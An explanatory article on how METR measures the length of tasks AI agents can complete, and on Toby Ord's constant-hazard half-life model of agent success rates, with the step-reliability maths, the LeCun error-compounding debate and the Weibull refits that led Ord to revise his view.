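# Constant failure rates and the length of tasks AI agents can complete

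## Task length, failure rates and half-lives

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and look things up. It receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones. Task length means the time a skilled human needs, not the time the agent takes. Researchers use the decline in success on longer tasks to measure how capable agents are, and since 2025 they have disagreed about what causes it.

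The decline is puzzling because an agent that can do a task that takes a person eight hours might be expected to do a sixteen-hour task as two eight-hour tasks in a row. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the agent has a half-life, which is the increase in task length that halves its success rate.

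On this view, saying that an agent "can do" a task leaves out how likely it is to succeed. In Ord's example, an agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right but only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's work right, which is too low to say that it can do two-day tasks.

### How METR measures agents against human time

Ord was explaining measurements by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. These professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts,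 which a few very slow attempts raise less than they would raise an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timing.

The researchers then ran each agent about eight times on each task. (METR now does six runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page for new measurements.) Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, a run succeeds if it reaches a score that represents human performance. An agent's success curve plots its success rate against task length across many different tasks.

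The points on such a plot are noisy, so METR fits a smooth curve through them:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, and h and β are fitted to each agent's results. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve because it has the S shape of the logistic function when plotted against the logarithm of task length, so that each doubling takes up the same space.

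The same curve gives the horizons at other success rates. At 80% success, (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 1 and 0.77.

### The tasks

The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, all eight hours long.

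This suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR enlarged it to 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. The change tightened the estimates for the best models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's announcement of the new suite, disclosed that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and the shape of the success curve for long tasks depends on them.

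Even when human completion times are measured well, equal increases in time may not mean equal increases in difficulty. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its length, so every tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve without this assumption to 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with log length elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

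By spring 2026, the enlarged suite was also becoming too easy for the best models. In May, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and presented new evaluations of public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), these include more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than any in the original suite. The models were weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

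### Current horizons and doubling times

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the newest figure, citing The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. There are estimates with error bars for earlier models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 but warns against taking it literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses.

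| Model and release year | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | not stated | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4, March version (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
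| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

The four rows from METR are its January 2026 estimates. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so later versions may differ a little.

In their first plot of horizons against release dates, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon had doubled at nearly the same pace. With the enlarged suite, METR found doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling time of four months is closer to the post-2023 trend, although press accounts of the November update attribute it to the original chart.

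The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. Tasks of equal human length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite with many tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon and leaves the trend roughly unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, which METR ignores when it sets a task's length. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

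### What a time horizon is not

A time horizon measures how much human labour a task requires, not how long an agent can work unattended. Thomas Kwa made this the first point in a note on misreadings that METR published about nine months after the original paper. Agents usually do the work several times faster than people do. They take fewer actions, partly because they can often write a program in one go. A long run doesn't show a long horizon either, since an agent could spend all night on something a person would finish in an hour.

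Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. The parts of a long task depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. This matters for the opening puzzle, since most sixteen-hour tasks in METR's sense cannot be split into two eight-hour tasks that an agent could attempt separately. The second half depends on what happened in the first.

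The success curve used to find a 50% horizon averages over tasks of similar length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them may be far from 50%. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range around its horizon on the original suite. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

"Human time" means the time a task takes someone new to the job, such as a freelance contractor. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The horizons are also for tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa reported that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

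Kwa gives several warnings about high reliability, where the constant-hazard model makes its boldest predictions. Some work is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon does not show how long such tasks can be. The 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from a single curve fitted with two parameters, h and β. Better performance on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon. To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. METR's data include no such suite, so any 99% figure depends on an assumption about the curve's shape.

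### Survival probability, hazard and half-life

Ord took that assumption from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, such as patients after an operation or machine parts in use. It uses the survival probability S(t), which is the chance that a thing has not failed by time t, and the hazard rate, which is the chance that it fails in the next unit of time, given that it has not failed so far.

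The hazard rate counts only failures among items that are still working. If 10 out of 100 machines break in their first year and 9 of the remaining 90 break in their second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, even though fewer machines broke in the second. Hazard rates can also change with age. They rise for parts that wear out and fall for a batch with a few defective units, because the defective units break early and leave the sound ones behind.

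A constant hazard rate is the simplest case. In every unit of time the survival probability shrinks by the same factor, and the result is exponential decay:

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where λ is the hazard rate and h, equal to 0.693/λ, is the half-life. Radioactive atoms behave in this way. For an AI agent, t is task length in human time, S(t) is the success rate, and the half-life is the same thing as the 50% time horizon.

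An agent with a half-life of one hour has a hazard rate of about 1.15% per minute. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

Exponential decay is also memoryless, and it is the only survival curve with this property. If the agent has worked for three hours on a four-hour task without failing, its chance of getting through the last hour is 50%, the same as if it were starting a one-hour task. Ord remarked that this would be surprising in a system that reasons. A person three hours into a job has usually learned something about it, or made mistakes that they have to deal with in the fourth hour.

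The curve has only one free parameter, so the half-life determines every other horizon. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life (19 minutes for the agent in the example), the 90% horizon about a seventh (9 minutes), the 99% horizon about a seventieth (52 seconds) and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700 (5 seconds).

METR's log-logistic curve can match the exponential at the 50% point and still part from it elsewhere. These are the predicted success rates for two agents that both have a 50% horizon of one hour, with β set to 1 for the log-logistic curve:

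| Task length | Exponential | Log-logistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

The exponential curve and METR's curve are hard to tell apart on short tasks. Their predictions differ more clearly on tasks several times longer than a model's horizon. For the strongest models, these are the tasks METR has fewest of. Ord judged that the exponential fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's curve, with one free parameter instead of two, and claimed only that the hazard rate was roughly constant.

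Survival analysis follows one thing through time and records when it fails, whereas METR records only whether a run succeeded in the end, and its short and long tasks are different tasks. Reading a success curve as a survival curve therefore means assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is about as hard as a one-hour task. Ord expected a constant hazard rate because he pictured a task as a long series of steps, every one of which has to go right.

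## How reliability per step sets the length of task an agent can finish

Suppose that a task has n steps and that an agent gets each step right with probability p, its reliability per step. Suppose also that the task requires every step, that the agent cannot repair a wrong one, and that its luck on one step has no bearing on the next. Its chance of finishing the task is then p multiplied by itself n times:

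success rate = p^n

An agent with 99% reliability per step finishes 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. On thousand-step tasks it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

To find the longest task the agent can do at a chosen success level s, such as 50% or 80%, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p). Writing ε for the step error rate, 1 − p, gives a simpler version:

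n ≈ ln(1/s) / ε

The numerator of this fraction depends only on the success level (0.693 for 50% and 0.223 for 80%), and the denominator depends only on the agent. Halving the step error rate therefore doubles the number of steps at every success level.

| Reliability per step | Step error rate | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 | 22 |
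| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

### Why half a percentage point can double the horizon

A half-point gain in reliability adds about a third of a step to the 50% horizon at 90% reliability, but 69 steps at 99%. The derivative of the horizon with respect to p is about ln(1/s)/ε². For the 50% horizon, this is 69 at 90% reliability and a hundred times larger at 99%. It also quadruples between 99% and 99.5%, so the horizon grows by about twice the 35 steps it would gain if the derivative stayed at its 99% value.

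Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 90.5% removes one error in twenty and lengthens the horizon by about 5%, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% removes half of all errors.

A test that scores single steps can therefore make progress look slow when the length of task an agent can finish is growing fast. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2026) makes this argument and reports experiments on it. Because task length is so sensitive to reliability per step, it is also harder to predict. If a benchmark puts an agent's reliability per step at 99.5%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 86 to 346 steps.

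### From steps to human minutes

METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take people, so applying the formula to its data requires converting steps to minutes. If each step takes a person m minutes, a task of t minutes has t/m steps, the hazard rate is about ε/m per minute, and the half-life is about 0.693m/ε minutes. Reliability per step therefore can't be converted to a half-life in minutes without knowing how long a step takes. With 99% reliability per step, the half-life is 11.5 minutes if a step takes a person ten seconds and 11.5 hours if it takes ten minutes.

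Ord argued that the model does not depend on an arbitrary choice of step, because under a constant hazard rate a task has the same chance of success however it is divided. One of his examples is a 60-minute task that can also be treated as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of completing the 60-minute task. It succeeds on 89.1% of 10-minute tasks, and 0.891⁶ is 0.5. It succeeds on 79.4% of 20-minute tasks and completes forty 1-minute tasks in a row 63% of the time, and 0.794 × 0.63 is also 0.5.

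This works because exponential decay is the only memoryless survival curve. The claim that it does not matter how a task is divided into steps is therefore equivalent to the constant-hazard model, so it is not independent evidence for that model.

On the constant-hazard model, the improvement in AI agents looks small when expressed as reliability per minute. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour, which corresponds to 98.85% reliability for each minute the task would take a human. Cotra's estimate of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to 99.90%. The twelvefold increase in horizon therefore reflects a rise of about one percentage point in reliability per minute.

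Human minutes may not all carry the same risk of failure, though. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which implies nearly equal success rates. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones, since the longer task has fifteen times as many minutes in which to fail. In that range, at least on METR's suite, tasks that take humans longer do not seem to give an AI many more chances to go wrong.

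### How long high reliability takes to arrive

The ratio between two of an agent's horizons is the same however good the agent is, because the step error rate cancels out when one horizon is divided by the other. The 80% horizon, for example, is about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord's quick check is that three stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, chance of all succeeding.

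The ratios for 99% and 99.9% are more exactly 1/69 and 1/693, which match the numbers in the table of steps. An agent with a 99% chance of finishing each piece of work has a 50% chance of finishing 69 in a row, so a task it can do half the time is 69 times as long as one it can do 99% of the time. Ord's preprint has a misprint of 1/70 for the 99.9% ratio, and the web version has the correct 1/700. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten.

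Ord converted these ratios into waiting times, assuming that horizons keep doubling at a steady pace. The 99% horizon must grow 69-fold to match the current 50% horizon, which takes log₂(69), or 6.1, doublings. At seven months per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach any given length 43 months after the 50% horizon does. The last column uses the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported for recent models.

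| Success level | Share of 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Lag at 7 months per doubling | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |

For a doubling time of seven months, Ord rounded the lags to one, two, four and six years, with two more years for each further nine of reliability. Each further nine requires a tenfold increase in task length, or 3.3 doublings, which takes almost exactly one year at the newer pace. At METR's own doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, it takes 14 months, with a range of 12 to 18 months across the confidence interval (107 to 161 days).

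These lags depend on the doubling time and on the shape of the success curve between 50% and 99%, but not on the absolute size of any horizon, which ErnestScribbler found much less certain than the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues' results imply that β in METR's log-logistic curve is between 0.77 and 1. The 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about 1/390 if β is 0.77. At seven months per doubling, the lag for 99% rises from 3.6 years to 3.9 years if β is 1, and to 5 years if β is 0.77.

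The calculation also assumes that horizons at every success level double at the same pace. METR expects this to hold at high reliability because it has roughly held at 50% and 80%. It must hold if the hazard rate is constant, because every horizon is then a fixed fraction of the half-life.

In the web version of the paper, Ord argued that whatever the survival curve, cutting the hazard rate k-fold throughout a task lengthens every horizon k-fold, and that nothing else lengthens them all by the same factor. This is true of a constant hazard rate but not in general. Suppose an agent's hazard rate falls during a task in proportion to one over the square root of the time so far. The total hazard it faces then grows with the square root of task length, so halving the hazard rate throughout makes every horizon four times as long. Equal doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons are therefore compatible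 with a constant hazard rate but are not evidence for one.

### LeCun's argument that errors are fatal

Before METR measured any time horizons, people in AI knew the formula p^n from an argument that large language models could not work. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and then also at Meta, made the argument in a 2023 debate at the university on whether language models need sensory grounding. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces his posts about it.

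LeCun pictured a tree of all possible token sequences, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Every new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. He argued that training and fine-tuning on human feedback can reduce e, but can't remove the problem as long as the model generates text token by token. In his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he still called such models "doomed". He wanted to replace them with systems that plan by predicting the outcomes of possible actions before choosing among them.

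Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculated that the half-life would be about 70 tokens if the error rate per token, e, is 1% and 700 tokens if it is 0.1%, so even the better model would rarely write a few pages without a fatal error.

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a commenter called Razied, who suggested why a model might not recover from a mistake. A model learns from text that people wrote. While commenting on a chess game, it may write that the queen is gone when it is still on the board, a mistake that chess books do not contain. It then continues as if the statement were true, which takes it further from its training data and makes other errors more likely. On this account, the error rate rises after the first mistake, which is worse than p^n predicts.

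Razied also noted that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", merely doubles the length of text a model can keep coherent. The horizon formula gives the same relationship, but how discouraging it is depends on how often the error rate halves. If the constant-hazard model is right, METR's trend means the hazard rate has halved about every seven months since 2019, and faster lately.

The main reply was that LeCun's formula leaves out recovery. A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so its chance of ending with the right answer can go up as the text gets longer. One commenter in the same discussion thought this refuted LeCun outright. Another pointed out that LeCun's argument would apply equally to evolution and science, which correct their errors through natural selection and experiment. Razied accepted part of this, saying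 that grammar might never break down, however long the text. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, and a model can learn from these how to carry on. Razied expected scientific papers to be harder because scientists rarely publish their mistakes and corrections.

LeCun acknowledged one of the assumptions, that errors are independent. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of his slide with the words "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman in which LeCun called this a strong assumption and Fridman asked whether generation might correct itself.

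The token-by-token version does not fit today's agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Runs can exceed 20 million tokens, and capable models make a profit in most of them. If every wrong token were fatal, an agent would need an error rate below one in 28 million to get through 20 million tokens even half the time. It is far more likely that most wrong tokens do little harm or that the agent corrects them. This objection applies much less to Ord's model because it counts only the errors that make the task fail, at whatever rate they occur per minute the task would take a human.

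### When the agent repairs its errors

Prompt repair is easy to add to the formula. Suppose the agent catches and fixes a fraction r of its errors before they do any damage. The step error rate falls from ε to ε(1 − r), and the horizon becomes

n ≈ ln(1/s) / (ε(1 − r))

Catching half of all errors doubles the horizon, and catching 90% lengthens it tenfold, from 69 steps to about 690 for an agent with a 1% error rate. Catching more errors brings increasing returns, as improving reliability does. Going from 90% to 95% caught doubles the horizon again, because half as many errors get through.

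This assumes that checking never does harm, but an agent may "fix" something that was already right. If these false fixes break a fraction f of all steps, the error rate becomes roughly ε(1 − r) + f. With a 1% error rate, 90% of errors caught and f at 0.1%, the horizon is about 350 steps, half of what it would be if the checker broke nothing. The same checker can raise the error rate of a more reliable agent. If the agent makes only one error in 2,000 steps, the checker removes at most that one and adds two.

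The algebra also weakens Ord's inference that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, which he based on the good fit of exponential decay. An agent that promptly repairs a constant 90% of its errors still has a constant hazard rate, though a lower one, so its success rate also falls exponentially with task length. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show whether an agent makes few errors or makes many and fixes most of them.

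Late recovery does change the shape of the success curve. Miranda suggests comparing p^n with a model in which an agent that goes off track has some chance of getting back at each step. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance per step of going off track and, once off, a 10% chance per step of returning. Over many steps, its probability of being on track levels off at 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%, however long the task is. With p = 0.99, p^n gives about 0.7% at 500 steps.

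Few real tasks allow every error to be repaired, since an agent can delete data that it cannot restore. If one error in ten is beyond repair, the success rate first drops towards 91% and then, instead of levelling off, keeps falling with a half-life of a little over 700 steps. On long tasks, the errors that matter most are therefore those that the agent cannot undo or never notices. Miranda proposes fitting both models to the success rates of systems that use a strict checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, but does not report a result.

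### When the agent votes on each step

An agent can also reduce its errors without being able to recognise them. It does every step three times and keeps the answer that at least two of the tries agree on. If the tries fail independently, the vote goes wrong only when two or three of them fail, which has probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

Taking the majority answer from three independent tries at each step cuts a 1% error rate to 0.03% and raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300. The true horizon should be a little longer, because two wrong tries outvote a right one only if they make the same mistake. With five tries per step, the horizon would be about 70,000 steps.

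Voting multiplies the horizon by roughly 1/(3ε), where ε is the error rate per step, so it helps reliable agents most. With a 10% error rate, the horizon grows from 6.6 steps to 24, while with a 0.1% error rate it grows more than 300-fold. Voting makes no difference at a 50% error rate, and above that it can increase errors because a common mistake can win the vote.

The large gains depend on errors being independent across tries, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Suppose one error in ten is shared by every try. With a 1% error rate, shared errors occur on 0.1% of steps, and voting cannot remove them. Three tries then give a horizon of about 560 steps instead of 2,300, and adding more tries cannot raise it above 693. If only one error in a hundred is shared, three tries give about 1,760 steps and the limit is 6,931.

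METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that shared failures are common at the level of whole tasks. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so a vote among those attempts could not have found a right answer. Voting on small steps may work better, but it requires steps whose answers an agent can compare. An agent can check whether two calculations match, but two designs for the same software may differ in every line and both be fine.

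### When steps differ in difficulty or fail together

The formula uses the same p for every step, although real steps are not all equally hard. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025) replied to the argument about text generation by citing evidence that errors concentrate in the 5 to 10% of tokens where the model makes a decision that matters, while the rest are increasingly predictable. Applying the error rate of the hard tokens to all of them therefore greatly underestimates the chance of success. If 50 of a text's 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the chance of getting through the text without an error is 61%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 carry that risk.

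Concentrating errors in key tokens does not by itself prevent exponential decay. When error rates are small, the chance of finishing a task depends almost entirely on their sum, and hardly on how they are spread over the steps. If a text twice as long has twice as many key tokens, doubling its length still squares the chance of success. Success would decay more slowly than exponentially with length only if the number of key tokens grew more slowly than the text.

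The assumption that a task requires every step is also too strict for some work. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and an agent that leaves one path in LeCun's smaller tree may still reach another correct answer. Steps that do not affect the result do not count toward n, so if half of an agent's steps are like this, its horizon is twice as long as the formula gives for its raw error rate.

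Errors within a run can also depend on one another. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They cite research in which coding agents showed measurable signs of strain before they failed, which a memoryless process would not produce. In other research they cite, failures clustered at a particular stage of the work. In Vending-Bench, every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear link to how full the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) was. A model that usually does well and occasionally collapses can have the same average success rate as one that gets steadily worse during a run, but a very different pattern of failures.

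Differences between tasks affect the success curve more than differences between steps within a task. If half the steps in a hundred-step task have an error rate of 1.9% and the other half 0.1%, the agent succeeds 36% of the time, almost exactly as it would if every step had the average error rate of 1%. If instead half the tasks have an error rate of 1.9% at every step and the other half 0.1%, the average success rate at a hundred steps is 53%. At 500 steps it is 30%, compared with 0.7% for a 1% error rate at every step, because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks but still completes many of the easy ones.

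This variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length is a difficulty mixture. Every task in the example has a constant hazard rate, but the success curve across all of them has a much thicker tail than an exponential, so the hazard rate appears to fall. Ord noted in a footnote that a constant hazard rate could hold for every task in METR's suite even if it did not show in the combined results.

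## Evidence from success rates on short and long tasks

If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its half-life determines its whole success curve, so METR's data can be used to check whether real success curves have the predicted shape. Ord made the first check by eye. He took a chart from Kwa and colleagues' paper that showed six agents' success rates with METR's log-logistic curves, and drew an exponential curve over each. The exponentials fit the data better than METR's curves for some agents and worse for others. He did no formal test and listed one as further work.

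Human success rates did not fit an exponential. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then give them 25% on three-hour tasks, 12.5% on six-hour tasks and 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20% at twelve hours. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. His other explanation was that the human curve pools people of different ability. Like a mixture of task difficulties, this would make the curve fall more slowly than an exponential even if each person had a constant hazard rate. Another weakness of the human data is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, according to Thomas Kwa's note on limitations for METR (2026).

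### The 80% horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. Ord compared this with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He judged the difference to be within the margin of error. The ratios for later AI models are further from the prediction. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts by tdo (2025).

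| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope β | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant-hazard model | any | any | 0.32 | above 1 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 1.01 | Ord |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 0.91 | tdo |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 0.81 | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.60 | METR |

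The first three models' results come from METR's original suite, and those for Opus 4.6 come from the enlarged one. Both horizons in a ratio must come from the same version. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR (2026) changed the suite, so dividing its old 80% horizon by its new 50% horizon would give a misleading 0.12. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made every curve a little too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons. This affects the first three ratios but not the one for Opus 4.6, which METR calculated after the correction. For models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, the test would depend on measurements that METR calls unreliable.

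In METR's method the ratio contains the same information as the slope β, since it equals 4^(−1/β). So the test really asks what slope METR's curve would have if an agent's success fell exponentially. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate. On METR's curve, the logarithm of the odds falls by β for every unit increase in the logarithm of task length, whatever the length. On an exponential with hazard rate λ, it falls by

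λt / (1 − e^(−λt))

If the failure rate is constant, the log-odds of success fall against log task length with a slope of 1 for the shortest tasks, 1.39 at the half-life and about 3 at four half-lives. Because the slope never goes below 1, a log-logistic curve fitted to exponential data should also have a slope above 1, apart from noise. A slope above 1 means that the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends checking for this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is on the borderline, and the other three models fail the check. A single exponential therefore does not describe their success across METR's suite, although a mixture of tasks with different constant hazard rates could produce the same curves.

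The size of the failure is much less certain. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 after changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore rose from 0.10 to at least 0.22. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the fit makes the whole curve shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

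Differences between the other models in the table also rest on little data. The 50% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 were between one and four hours, and *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The fall in the ratio from 0.22 to 0.18 is too small to interpret.

### Weibull curves and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton made the kind of formal comparison that Ord had asked for. He fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, which add one parameter to the exponential. In terms of the 50% horizon h, the success rate is

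S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When the curve shape κ is 1, the curve is exponential and the hazard rate is constant. Otherwise the hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it falls with task length if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. With κ at 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles. A task twice as long as the 50% horizon then has a success rate of 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard rate.

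Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. Zhao reports Hamilton's estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The estimate for people agrees with the chart that caught Ord's attention, since a Weibull curve with κ at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half predicts 22% success at twelve hours. Larger and more capable models differed in the curve's other parameter, which lowers the hazard rate by the same factor at every task length, but their values of κ were not systematically different.

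Ord accepted the result on 4 February, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He changed his mind because κ was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin each time. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it includes.

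The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fourteen estimates below 1 are not independent. All the models attempted largely the same tasks, with the same estimates of how long those tasks take people, so a quirk of the suite that makes one model's curve too shallow will probably do the same to the rest.

One of Hamilton's estimates also puzzled Ord. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord was quite sure that its κ would be close to the human value. Instead, its κ was similar to that of other models, while its overall hazard rate was close to the human level. Ord suspected noise. Some of the discrepancy may be due to a fitting mistake that METR corrected a month after Ord wrote. The mistake had raised the 50% horizons of strong models by up to about a quarter and lowered their 80% horizons.

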